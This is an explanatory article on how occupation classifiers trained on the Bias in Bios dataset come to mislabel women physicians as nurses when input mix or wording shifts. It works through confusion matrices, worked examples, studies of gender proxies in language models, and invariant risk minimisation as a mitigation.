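# When an occupation classifier starts labelling too many people as nurses: input shift, gender stereotype and fairness audits

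## What is an occupation classifier, and what does it mean for its labels to drift?

An occupation classifier is a model that assigns a text about a person, such as a short biography or a survey answer, one job label from a fixed list. Recruiters, job sites and statistical agencies use such models to sort more texts than their staff could read. The labels drift when their mix or their errors change over time once the model is in use. This can happen even if nobody modifies the model, because the people being classified or the texts about them have changed.

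One possible drift is that the classifier labels more people as nurses. Some of the increase may be correct because the data contain more nurses, and some may come from the classifier mistaking women in other jobs for nurses. No published incident matches this case exactly, so the evidence comes from controlled experiments, statistical agencies' coding systems and related models in use.

### The task

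Suppose a clinic's website carries this biography: "Helen Marsh is a physician. She trained in Leeds and has spent eleven years on a heart ward, where she cares for patients after surgery and teaches their families to manage medicines at home." The classifier receives only the second sentence. The right answer is "physician", but the sentence could also describe a nurse, and a human reader would hesitate too. A model can use the word "she" to choose between them, even though it gives no information about Marsh's work.

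De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues set up the task this way in *Bias in Bios* (2019). Their simplest classifier uses a "bag of words", a record of which words occur in the text, regardless of order. For each job, it learns a weight for every word. To label a biography, it adds up the weights of the biography's words for each job and picks the job with the highest total. They also tested two versions that use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what words mean.

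General-purpose language models can attempt the task without being trained on it. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) gave 16 open models biographies and asked them to pick each person's job from a list of 28. The smallest model got 13.9% right, which is worse than answering "professor" every time (30.0%). *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses a narrower test with only two options per biography, pairing "nurse" with "physician".

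### Where occupation classifiers are used

Occupation classifiers appeal to recruiters because they save labour. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe recruiters who browse candidates' websites to work out each person's current occupation. According to LinkedIn's *Titles*, the platform maps each position to a list of standard titles. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment AI, includes a task that places a candidate in a tree of occupations.

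Job and career recommendation depends on the same step. In *STEP* (2026), a commercial classifier mapped résumé entries to a European list of up to 3,007 occupations. The researchers accepted a label only if the classifier's confidence exceeded 0.45. They retried the remaining entries with a standardised job title and a stricter cut-off of 0.85, and marked the rest "unknown". With cut-offs like these, a change in the texts can move people between "nurse" and "unknown" as well as between jobs. A wrong label can also strongly affect which vacancies a person sees. In one recommender tested in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), the match on occupation makes up about a third of the score for each vacancy, and skills within the occupation make up another third. If a classifier supplied the occupation, a physician labelled "nurse" would see mostly the wrong vacancies.

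Statistical agencies use classifiers to turn free-text answers into codes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) runs a survey that collects employers' descriptions of workplace injuries. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) gives the example of a worker with the job title "RN" who strained their back while catching a patient. The correct occupation code is 29-1141, registered nurse. Machine learning assigned 26% of the survey's occupation codes for 2014 and about 85% of all its codes, including those for injuries, by 2019, according to BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. In Australia, six government agencies and eight other bodies were using a shared occupation coder by September 2025, and the statistics bureau planned to use it for the 2026 Census, according to APSC's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service*.

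These official coders usually receive the job title, which the research task removes. A title such as "RN" is nearly enough to identify the occupation, so pronouns and other hints of gender have less influence on the label. Error rates from biographies without titles are therefore a poor guide to an official coder's error rates.

### The Bias in Bios dataset

De-Arteaga and colleagues built the dataset that much of the research uses. They searched sixteen 2014–2018 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for English lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They used the job title as the label and the rest of the biography as the input. The dataset contains 397,340 biographies in 28 jobs, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers, with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly, words).

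A slightly smaller public release, LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, is 4.78% nurses and 10.35% physicians, and 46.1% of its biographies describe women. The share of women differs sharply from job to job. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, found that, among 8,000 biographies from five medical jobs, women were 91% of the nurses, 52% of the physicians and 15% of the surgeons. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, give counts for all 28 jobs, but their table's headings for women and men are swapped, so nurses appear to be mostly men.

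Each person's gender label comes from the pronouns in their biography. The person, or someone who knows them, usually writes the biography, so De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the pronouns as a likely sign of how the person identifies. They acknowledge that a two-gender model "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". Because the labels cover only two genders, the dataset cannot be used to measure how often a classifier mislabels non-binary people. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) points out that US occupational statistics also use two genders, so they do not provide the missing data.

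The public release also limits the study of drift, because it gives a text, a job and a gender for each biography but no date. Researchers who want to see how a classifier behaves when its inputs change have to create the change themselves, by resampling or editing the biographies.

### How to count right and wrong labels

A confusion matrix is a table that shows how often people in each actual job receive each label. The invented example below covers 1,000 people in two jobs and splits each job by gender.

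| True job and gender | Label "physician" | Label "nurse" | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women physicians | 240 | 60 | 300 | 80% |
| Men physicians | 285 | 15 | 300 | 95% |
| Women nurses | 18 | 342 | 360 | 95% |
| Men nurses | 8 | 32 | 40 | 80% |
| All | 551 | 449 | 1,000 | |

The last column is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people in a job whom the classifier labels correctly. If Y is the true job, Ŷ the classifier's label and A the gender, the TPR for gender a and job y is P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a), where the bar means "given that". The TPR gender gap is the women's rate minus the men's. Here it is −15 percentage points for physicians and +15 for nurses. De-Arteaga and colleagues keep the sign, which shows which gender has the lower rate. Prost and colleagues drop the sign and average over all jobs, which gives a single number but no longer shows the direction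 of the gaps.

Precision is the share of people with a given label who really hold that job, P(Y = y | Ŷ = y). The table has 449 "nurse" labels for only 400 nurses. Of those labels, 374 are right, so the precision is 83%. The other 75 are false nurse labels, given to people who are not nurses, and 60 of those people are women.

### Three ways the inputs can change

Let X stand for the text. The probability of meeting a given text, job and gender together is a product of three factors:

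P(X, Y, A) = P(Y) × P(A | Y) × P(X | Y, A)

Any change in the inputs must alter at least one of them, and each factor has its own kind of shift.

- Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), that is, in how many people hold each job. A hospital group that hires more nurses produces one.
- Composition shift is a change in P(A | Y), the gender mix within a job, for example more women among physicians.
- Wording shift is a change in P(X | Y, A), the way texts describe people of the same job and gender. A new website template that asks physicians to write about patient care rather than qualifications could cause one.

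The next table applies each shift separately to the invented example. The classifier is the same throughout.

| Change | "Nurse" labels | False nurse labels | Precision | TPR, women physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 449 | 75 | 83% | 80% |
| Prevalence: nurses rise from 400 to 600 of the 1,000 | 611 | 50 | 92% | 80% |
| Composition: women rise from 300 to 420 of the 600 physicians | 467 | 93 | 80% | 80% |
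| Wording: new texts make 90 women physicians look like nurses, up from 60 | 479 | 105 | 78% | 70% |

The largest rise in "nurse" labels comes with the fewest mistakes. A count of labels alone is therefore a poor alarm.

The TPR for women physicians changes only in the last row, as expected. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that if P(X | Y, A) stays the same, a fixed classifier keeps the same true and false positive rates within each group, while precision can change. Their proof is for a yes-or-no label, but with 28 jobs the same reasoning holds for each true job separately. It fails when all non-nurses are grouped together, because physicians are easier to mistake for nurses than painters are, and the mix of the two can change.

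A composition shift does change the rate for a job as a whole. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) consider a change in the gender mix within one class while P(Y) and P(X | Y, A) stay fixed. The overall TPR then changes linearly with the mix, with a slope equal to the TPR gender gap, so the mix has no effect if there is no gap. For the invented physicians, the overall TPR is 95% − 15% × (share of women), so it falls from 87.5% when half are women to 84.5% when 70% are.

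Other authors divide the changes differently. Asiaee and Aryan work with P(Y | A), the share of each gender that holds a job, which changes under both a prevalence shift and a composition shift. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y) that leaves P(X | Y, A) unchanged. "Covariate shift" often means that only P(X) changes, but *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a change in the distribution of the features given their causes, which in its skin-disease example is P(X | Y, A).

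In practice, these shifts tend to occur together. Schrouff and colleagues tested a classifier of skin conditions from US clinics on cases from Colombia. The patients in Colombia were older, some conditions were more or less common, and the images differed. An occupation classifier used in a new country or on a new website could well face the same mixture of shifts.

### Drift or a changed model?

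A fixed model always gives the same text the same label, so its totals change only when the texts do. Totals can also jump because someone has changed the system, and from the outside the two causes look alike. Lightcast, a company that sells labour-market data, replaced its UK occupation classifier in April and May 2025. In *Changes to UK SOC 2020 classification on UK job postings and profiles*, it told clients to expect some shifts between occupations, although the postings and profiles were the same. BLS moved its injury survey to neural networks for 2018 and to transformers, a newer type of neural network, for 2021.

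The list of jobs can change too. When the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) adopted a new edition of its occupation codes, an error in the changeover put some survey answers under the wrong job, although the respondents had done nothing different. ONS (2022) rated 209 of the 412 detailed codes as potentially highly affected.

Running a saved set of old texts through the system again can distinguish these cases from drift, because their labels will change only if the system has changed. ONS plans a check of this kind for a coding tool that relies on Google's language models, which Google can update on its own schedule. According to ONS's *Survey Assist*, the tool will report regularly on a fixed dataset, partly to measure the effect of such updates. At the time of that record, the tool was still in development and could not yet code occupations.

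### Why "nurse" is a stereotyped label

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) classes an occupation as female-stereotyped based only on whether women hold at least 60% of its jobs in US labour figures. In Bias in Bios, 91% of nurses are women, far above that threshold. But the share of women in nursing is a fact about the workforce. It becomes a stereotype when a person or model uses someone's gender as evidence that she is a nurse.

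The concern is wrong labels that depend on gender. Being labelled a nurse is not demeaning, and a classifier that finds more nurses because there are more of them is working correctly. But if Helen Marsh's biography is labelled "nurse", a recruiter who searches for physicians will not find her. If the same text with "he" in place of "she" is labelled "physician", her gender caused the error. Men can lose out too, like the eight male nurses in the invented table who were labelled physicians.

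De-Arteaga and colleagues ran this kind of swap on their test biographies. They illustrate their definition with women surgeons whom the classifier labels "nurse" until the pronouns are changed, though "nurse" is not among the five most frequent wrong labels they list for women. They caution that the swap shows only which job the classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's words. If the person were of the other gender, much else in the biography might differ too.

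## Why do classifiers associate women with nursing?

Classifiers associate women with nursing because most of the nurses in their training data are women, and they learn to use any clue that helps predict the job. If "she" is more common in nurses' biographies than in physicians', a model can make fewer mistakes overall by treating "she" as evidence for "nurse". A larger share of the remaining mistakes will then affect women physicians.

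### How training gives weight to gender

Developers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to make its average error on labelled examples as low as possible. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) reports that the training part of the Bias in Bios dataset contains 11,189 women and 1,127 men who are nurses, and 13,156 women and 13,492 men who are physicians. Suppose the phrase "cares for patients after surgery" appears in 10% of the nurses' biographies and 5% of the physicians', regardless of gender. With these invented percentages, the phrase would appear in the following numbers of biographies.

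| | Nurses | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,119 | 658 |
| Men | 113 | 675 |

A classifier that could use only this phrase would make the fewest mistakes by labelling everyone "physician", which would be wrong for all 1,232 nurses. If it could also use gender, labelling the women "nurse" and the men "physician" would cut the mistakes to 771. Those mistakes include all 658 women physicians but no male physicians. Training favours the second rule because average error counts each mistake equally, whoever it affects.

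A formula separates the contributions of gender and of the other words. The odds of "nurse" against "physician" are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. For a text with a gender cue a, such as "she", and other words w, the logarithm of the odds is a sum of three terms:

log [P(nurse | text) / P(physician | text)] =
log [P(nurse) / P(physician)] (the prior)
\+ log [P(a | nurse) / P(a | physician)] (the gender-cue term)
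\+ Σ log [P(w | nurse) / P(w | physician)] (the job-word term, summed over the words)

If the total is above zero, "nurse" is the more likely label. The formula is exact only if the words and the gender cue occur independently of one another within each job. Real biographies violate this "naive Bayes" assumption.

With the counts above and natural logarithms, the prior is −0.77, because there are fewer nurses than physicians. The gender-cue term is +0.61 for a woman and −1.71 for a man, so replacing "he" with "she" multiplies the odds of "nurse" by about 10. The classifier labels a woman a nurse if her other words raise the odds of "nurse" by a factor of at least 1.2, but for a man the factor must be at least 12. The phrase in the example raises the odds by a factor of 2, so the classifier labels the women as nurses but not the men.

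The simplest classifier in the Bias in Bios study uses logistic regression, which, like naive Bayes, adds up a weight for each word (UMass Amherst lecture slides, 2017). Naive Bayes works out each word's weight separately, while logistic regression learns all the weights together so that related words do not count twice (O'Connor, 2020, *Logistic Regression Classifiers*). For example, "she" and "her" usually appear together, so they share the weight. The factor of 10 is therefore only a rough guide to what a trained model would learn. The direction is the same, because if a model underestimates how many of the biographies containing "she" belong to nurses, training will push the weight of "she" towards "nurse".

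### What the Bias in Bios study found

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on 258,370 biographies and tested them on 99,335 others. The first uses a bag of words. The second applies logistic regression to the average of a biography's word embeddings. The third is a neural network that processes the words both forwards and backwards and learns how much weight, or "attention", to give each one.

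They trained each classifier once on the full text and once on scrubbed text, from which they had deleted the person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs". The table gives the main results.

| Classifier | Correlation of TPR gender gap with share of women, full text | Same correlation, scrubbed text | Labels that change when pronouns are swapped | Gender guessed correctly from scrubbed text |
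|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% | 65.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% | not reported |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% | 68.2% |

The two correlation columns show how closely the gender gap follows the share of women across the 28 jobs. The gap is how much better the classifier recognises women than men in a job, and it tends to be higher in jobs with a larger share of women. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gap rises in a straight line with the share of women, but it would not show how large the gaps are. Scrubbing made the gaps smaller and left overall accuracy roughly the same, but the correlation remained strong.

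In one of the clearest cases, the bag-of-words classifier, given the full text, recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. The same pattern disadvantages men in nursing because they are the minority there.

These results cover people whose occupations the classifier failed to recognise, and do not show how many people it wrongly labelled as nurses. A woman surgeon, for example, might have been mislabelled as a "physician" or "professor" rather than a "nurse".

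### How the gaps compound an imbalance

Suppose a recruiter uses the classifier to find surgeons and contacts only those it labels correctly. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that if the minority gender in a job also has the lower true positive rate, its share of the people found will be smaller than its share of the job. Let π be the minority's share of the job. The proof takes two lines:

1. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of minority to majority among the people found is [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR of minority / TPR of majority].
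2. If the minority's TPR is lower, the second factor is below 1, so the ratio is below π / (1 − π) and the minority's share is below π.

Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier identified correctly. The theorem also applies to men in nursing. In the invented example of 1,000 people, men are 10% of the nurses but only 8.6% of the nurses labelled correctly (32 of 374).

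The loss grows if one classifier's output becomes the next one's input. If the rates for surgeons stayed the same, a second round would reduce the women's share from 11.6% to 9.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds with their neural network, letting the gap change with the gender mix, and the minority's share kept shrinking. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but does not forecast any workforce, because it leaves out the new members a real profession gains every year. Whether the loss is also unjust depends partly on how the original imbalance arose.

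### What happens when the pronouns are swapped

Women's and men's biographies may differ in other ways, so a gap between women and men does not prove that the classifier responds to pronouns. To isolate their effect, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the first names from the test biographies, replaced each pronoun and title with the other gender's, and ran the same classifiers again. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the labels changed, or roughly 4,600 to 12,100 biographies. Some of these changes may have come from removing the names rather than changing the pronouns.

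They then looked for people whom the bag-of-words classifier labelled correctly only after the swap. The five largest figures for women were:

| True job | Wrong label before the swap | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rapper | Model | 14.7% |
| Pastor | Teacher | 8.5% |
| Software engineer | Professor | 6.5% |
| Surgeon | Professor | 4.8% |
| Surgeon | Physician | 3.8% |

The study's example of women surgeons being labelled "nurse" is not in the top five, so its figure is at most 3.8%. The same limit applies to women physicians labelled "nurse". The test provides good evidence that pronouns affect labels, but little evidence that "nurse" is the usual mistake.

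The paper is also unclear about what the percentages are shares of. It defines them as shares of the people in a job whose label becomes correct after the swap. The figures for each job would then add up to 100% across the 27 possible wrong labels. But the largest figure for male yoga teachers is 3.3%, so their figures add up to at most about 89%. The percentages may instead be shares of all the women or men in the job.

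### Why scrubbing is not enough

Scrubbing names, pronouns and titles from biographies did not eliminate the gaps in true positive rate between women and men, so the two groups' scrubbed biographies must still differ within the same job. If the only differences had been in the scrubbed words, any classifier would have had the same true positive rate for both.

De-Arteaga and colleagues checked this directly by training models to guess a person's gender from a scrubbed biography. They trained the models on biographies of 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 jobs, and balanced the test data similarly. Without this balance, a model could score well by recognising nurses and guessing "woman". The models were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

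They did this partly through proxies, words or features that carry information about gender without stating it. The neural network trained to guess gender gave the most attention to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". None of these is on the list of deleted words, and a biography can mention women as patients or readers whatever the person's own gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the occupation network trained on scrubbed text gave more attention to "women" in every job than the one trained on unscrubbed text. It still responds to "she" if the word appears in a new text.

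Other proxies describe the work itself. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) looked for words that distinguish female from male nurses in scrubbed biographies. The women's words included "husband" and "midwife", and the men's included "emergency", "forces" and "mental". A midwife and an emergency nurse do different work, so deleting "midwife" and "emergency" would remove useful evidence about a person's job as well as clues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found so many words correlated with gender that they considered it impractical to delete them all.

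Newer models can also pick up gender from scrubbed text. Orgad and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify occupations. A second model could correctly predict gender from RoBERTa's internal representation of a biography 90.7% of the time with the original data and 68.8% of the time with scrubbed data.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) report higher figures from tests of nine embedding models on artificial CVs. The share of correct guesses was 96.9% to 99.5% for the original biographies and 74.5% to 80.2% after scrubbing. One of OpenAI's embedding models was the most accurate.

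The rise since 2019 is more likely to come from the data than from embeddings becoming much better at revealing gender. The lowest score, 74.5%, came from fastText, the same family of embeddings that De-Arteaga and colleagues used. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used CVs balanced by broad sector rather than by individual job, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising a female-dominated job.

### Where language models get the association

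A language model learns from a huge amount of general text before anyone trains it to classify biographies, so its association between women and nursing could come from that text, the biographies or both.

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) tried to separate the influence of the text first used to train BERT, an early language model, from that of the biographies they trained it on later. They measured how strongly BERT linked each job with "he" or "she" before the later training, and the share of women in each job in the biographies. The share of women explained more of the final model's gender gaps. However, the same jobs tend to be female-dominated in both sets of text, so this comparison cannot fully separate their effects.

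Changing the training data is a more direct test, but the results conflict. Orgad and colleagues removed biographies until each job had equal numbers of women and men. The correlation between RoBERTa's gender gaps and the original share of women fell from 0.76 to 0.32, and accuracy stayed at 86.1%. This supports the idea that the gender mix of the training data causes much of the pattern.

Baksi and colleagues found that balancing their data barely changed BERT's gender gaps, but deleting 75 words closely related to "he" or "she" reduced them. Orgad and colleagues got a different result from balancing, possibly because they used full biographies, whereas Baksi's team had already removed the pronouns, so their model depended on other words.

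### What current language models associate with nursing

People can also ask a language model for someone's job without first training it on biographies. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models this way in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. They took 270 biographies for each of the 28 jobs, with names and pronouns removed, and inserted each of 470 first names in turn, making about 3.55 million prompts per model. Because every name appeared in the same texts, differences in wording between women's and men's biographies could not explain the results.

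The models tended to recognise a job more often when the name fitted its stereotype. Llama-3.1-8B generally recognised dietitians more often, and pastors less often, when their names were more common among women (the correlations between the share of women among people with a name and the true positive rate were 0.68 and −0.55). One dietitian's biography mentions a pregnancy, yet the model labelled its subject a "personal trainer" when the name was Duc, Hunter or Dakota and a "dietitian" when it was Ivory, Laquinta or Bonnie. An and colleagues also found biased labels for "nurse", but their measure of gender inside the model did not detect that bias.

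Like the 2019 correlations, these figures measure how consistent the pattern is, not how many people it affects. An and colleagues tested only models with up to about 8 billion parameters and leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

When a language model is given a name but no biography, how strongly it associates a job with gender can depend on the job. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) asked the open model Apertus-8B-Base to complete a sentence about what a named graduate wants to become. "Nurse" was a prominent answer for women's names. "Doctor" leaned towards men's names by 59.3% to 40.7%, while "lawyer" was almost even.

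Other studies reverse the question and ask which gender a model assumes for a given job:

- *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) recorded the likeliest pronoun for each job in ten open models. Seven chose "she" for "nurse" and "he" for "physician". One chose "he" for both and another chose "she" for both, so neither distinguished between the two jobs. The tenth chose "she" for "nurse" and "they" for "physician".
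- *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) asked models for names of people in various jobs. In both Persian and English, the names for nurses were mostly women's, and the differences between jobs were larger overall in Persian.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* follows these assumptions through the training of one model. The researchers asked four versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to write stories about people in 15 jobs, without stating the people's gender. The first version had been trained only on general text. The others had one, two or three further stages of training, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and then on tasks that a computer can check. A separate model judged the gender of each main character. Its judgement matched the intended gender in 90.5% of the stories where the researchers had specified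 one.

Women became more common with each further stage. Compared with the first version, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after one stage, 2.77 times after two and 3.14 times after all three. The example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male words, which the researchers consider too little to explain the rise. The odds varied more between jobs than between versions. Across all four versions, they were 7.40 times as high for nurses as for artists, but only 1.10 times as high for doctors as for artists.

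The later versions would give more false nurse labels only if they treated "she" as stronger evidence for "nurse" over "doctor", and the rise in women characters does not by itself show that they do. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on the odds of a woman among nurses divided by the odds among doctors, which is 7.40 / 1.10, or about 6.7. If training multiplies both odds by the same amount, the ratio stays the same. The study's statistical model assumes that each stage has the same effect on every job, so it cannot show whether the contrast between nurses and doctors grew. The researchers also did not ask OLMo 3 to work out anyone's job from a text, which is what an occupation classifier does.

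## How can new inputs produce more wrong "nurse" labels?

A fixed classifier produces more wrong "nurse" labels when its inputs include more of the people it tends to mistake for nurses, or when those people's texts start to look more like nurses' texts. The classifier learned in training to count "she" as evidence for "nurse", and new inputs change how often that causes a mistake.

### Four versions of a staff directory

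In this invented example, a staff directory lists 800 physicians, 200 of them women, and 200 nurses, 180 of them women. The classifier labels 10% of the female physicians and 2% of the male physicians "nurse". It correctly labels 95% of the female nurses and 80% of the male nurses, and labels the rest "physician". That makes 187 correct "nurse" labels and 32 false ones.

The directory then changes in one of three ways:

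- Composition shift: women rise from 200 to 500 of the 800 physicians.
- Wording shift: a new template makes physicians' biographies read more like nurses', and the classifier now labels 30% of the women physicians and 6% of the men "nurse".
- Prevalence shift: the number of nurses doubles to 400, with the same share of women.

| Case | People | "Nurse" labels | False nurse labels | Precision | Women physicians labelled "nurse" |
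|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 219 | 32 | 85% | 20 |
| Composition shift | 1,000 | 243 | 56 | 77% | 50 |
| Wording shift | 1,000 | 283 | 96 | 66% | 60 |
| Prevalence shift | 1,200 | 406 | 32 | 92% | 20 |

As in the earlier example, the largest rise is harmless, because all 187 extra labels go to real nurses. The composition shift adds only 24 labels, but all of them are wrong.

Under the composition shift, no individual physician becomes more likely to receive the wrong label. The directory simply contains more people from the group with the higher error rate. If N is the number of physicians, s the share who are women, and e_w and e_m the error rates for women and men, then:

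False nurse labels = N × [s × e_w + (1 − s) × e_m]

Each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of women therefore adds 800 × 0.1 × (10% − 2%) = 6.4 false labels.

The wording shift changes the error rates themselves. A template that treats everyone alike can still affect women more, because the gender cue has already brought them closer to the "nurse" label. With the word counts from Bias in Bios, a woman's other words had to multiply the odds of "nurse" by at least 1.2 to produce that label, and a man's by at least 12. If a physician's other words multiply the odds by 0.8, adding a phrase about patient care that doubles the odds raises the factor to 1.6. That is enough to change a woman's label to "nurse", but not a man's.

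A prevalence shift is harmless here only because the number of nurses is what grows. If the number of physicians doubled instead, the number of false "nurse" labels would also double, to 64, while the share of the directory labelled "nurse" would fall from 22% to 14%.

New occupations in the input can also produce wrong "nurse" labels. Suppose the directory adds midwives, but "midwife" is not on the classifier's list. The classifier has to assign each midwife an occupation from the list, and "nurse" is a likely choice. Every midwife labelled "nurse" would be an error, even though the classifier handles physicians exactly as before.

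Shifts that happen together can cause more errors than the sum of their separate effects. If the composition and wording shifts both happen, the classifier mislabels 30% of 500 women and 6% of 300 men as nurses, a total of 168 physicians. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline would give only 120. The combined total is higher because the new template affects women most, and there are now more of them.

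Shifts can also hide one another when their effects on the total number of "nurse" labels cancel out. Suppose the new template arrives just as the number of nurses falls from 200 to about 132. The classifier would still give out about 219 "nurse" labels, as it did at the start, but 96 of them would be false instead of 32.

### When every nurse is a man

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues tested an extreme composition shift using real biographies from Bias in Bios. They paired a job held mostly by men with one held mostly by women and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. In one training set, 99% of the people had the majority gender for their job, and in the other 80% did. In the test set, nobody had the majority gender for their job, so every nurse was a man and every physician was a woman.

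The classifier used DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to turn each biography into 768 numbers. The researchers left DistilBERT unchanged ("frozen") and trained only a simple formula that weighs those numbers. They also flipped 25% of the training labels but kept the test labels correct. Without the flipped labels, each job's vocabulary predicts the label so well that gender adds little to the prediction.

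After ordinary training, the classifier identified only 35.0% of the physicians and nurses correctly, on average over three runs, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The classifier had learned to rely on gender, and in the test set, predicting the job from gender would have been wrong every time.

Some of the errors are women physicians labelled "nurse", and others are male nurses labelled "physician". The study gives only one accuracy figure for each pair of jobs, so we can't tell how many errors are of each kind. But if the test set was half physicians and half nurses, like the training sets, the classifier must have labelled at least 30% of the women physicians "nurse", because getting every male nurse wrong would account for only 50 of the 65 percentage points of error. The total number of "nurse" labels may not have risen, since the male nurses labelled "physician" could offset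 the women physicians labelled "nurse".

No real directory is likely to change this much. The training sets also exaggerate the link between gender and job. The experiment treats physician as a male job, although the physicians in Bias in Bios are almost evenly split between men and women. The result shows that a change in gender mix alone can ruin a classifier that relies on gender, but it is little help in estimating how many errors an ordinary change would cause.

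### Training a classifier to ignore unstable cues

Grunenwald and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same biographies using invariant risk minimisation, and it identified 83.6% of the physicians and nurses correctly. Both classifiers used the same frozen encoder and had the same number of weights to learn. The encoder's 768 numbers therefore held enough information about the work to separate most physicians from nurses, but the classifier trained in the ordinary way had relied on gender instead.

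Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* and illustrated it with photographs of cows and camels. If most of the cows stand on grass, a model can learn to recognise grass rather than cows, and then fail on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that grass is an unreliable cue. Developers usually lose this information by mixing all their data together before training.

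In the physician and nurse experiment, the unreliable cue is gender. If we ignore the flipped labels, a woman in the first training set is 99 times as likely to be a nurse as a physician (99% against 1%). In the second set, she is 4 times as likely (80% against 20%). Ordinary training on the combined data learns a ratio of about 8.5, which is wrong for both sets and leads to very poor predictions on the test set.

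Invariant risk minimisation keeps the training sets apart and penalises such compromises. Let f be the score that the classifier gives a biography, positive for "nurse" and negative for "physician", with larger scores for greater confidence. Let R_e be the average error in training set e, measured so that confident mistakes cost more. The practical version of the method looks for the f that minimises:

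Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)² ]

The first term is what ordinary training minimises. The second works as follows:

1. Multiply every score by a number w. At w = 1 the scores stay as they are.
2. Check whether a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the error in set e. If so, the slope is not zero, and the classifier is too cautious or too confident for that set.
3. Square the slope and multiply it by λ, a number that the developer picks to set how much the penalty counts. Grunenwald and colleagues used 1,000 for the biographies.

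A classifier that relies on gender is underconfident in the 99% set and overconfident in the 80% set, so it incurs the penalty in both. Words that describe the work are about equally reliable in the two sets, so a classifier that uses only those words can avoid most of the penalty.

The method works only if the link between gender and job differs from one training set to another, because the penalty relies on detecting that difference. Grunenwald and colleagues built the difference into their data. They also cite earlier work on a different language task, where the method helped little when the sets were ordinary genres of text, and more when researchers had built the sets to differ in a known bias.

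The share of nurses also has to stay stable across training sets. If nurses make up half of one set and a tenth of another, the same biography should get different odds of "nurse" in each. The penalty then applies even to a classifier that ignores gender. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by keeping the two jobs balanced, but a developer with data from several hospitals could not assume that balance.

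Even when its conditions seem to hold, the practical version can fail. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple problem with two clues. One agreed with the correct answer 90% of the time in both training sets and the test. The other agreed 80% and 75% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test. The average test loss, a measure of error, was 0.18 for the ideal form of the method and 0.28 for ordinary training. It was 0.38 for the simplified form that the practical version approximates, so a method meant to protect against a shift did worse than ordinary training. All three gave the same yes-or-no answers, so the differences in loss came from how confident they were.

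### Similar jobs suffer more

Grunenwald and colleagues tested ten pairs of jobs, five with similar biographies and five with very different ones. To measure similarity, they averaged the numbers DistilBERT produced for up to 300 biographies per job and compared the averages. The table gives the accuracy for some of the pairs when the gender pattern was reversed.

| Jobs | Biographies | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
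|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney and paralegal | Similar | 8.4% | 47.1% |
| Physician and nurse | Similar | 35.0% | 83.6% |
| Chiropractor and nurse | Similar | 41.9% | 73.6% |
| DJ and nurse | Different | 47.1% | 91.7% |
| Rapper and nurse | Different | 52.7% | 87.0% |
| Rapper and paralegal | Different | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| Average of the five similar pairs | Similar | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| Average of the five different pairs | Different | 58.4% | 85.3% |

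When two jobs share most of their vocabulary, the words about the work distinguish them less well, so gender cues determine the label more often. Physicians and nurses both write about patients, hospitals and care, so a change in the gender mix of physicians is more likely to produce false nurse labels than the same change among software engineers.

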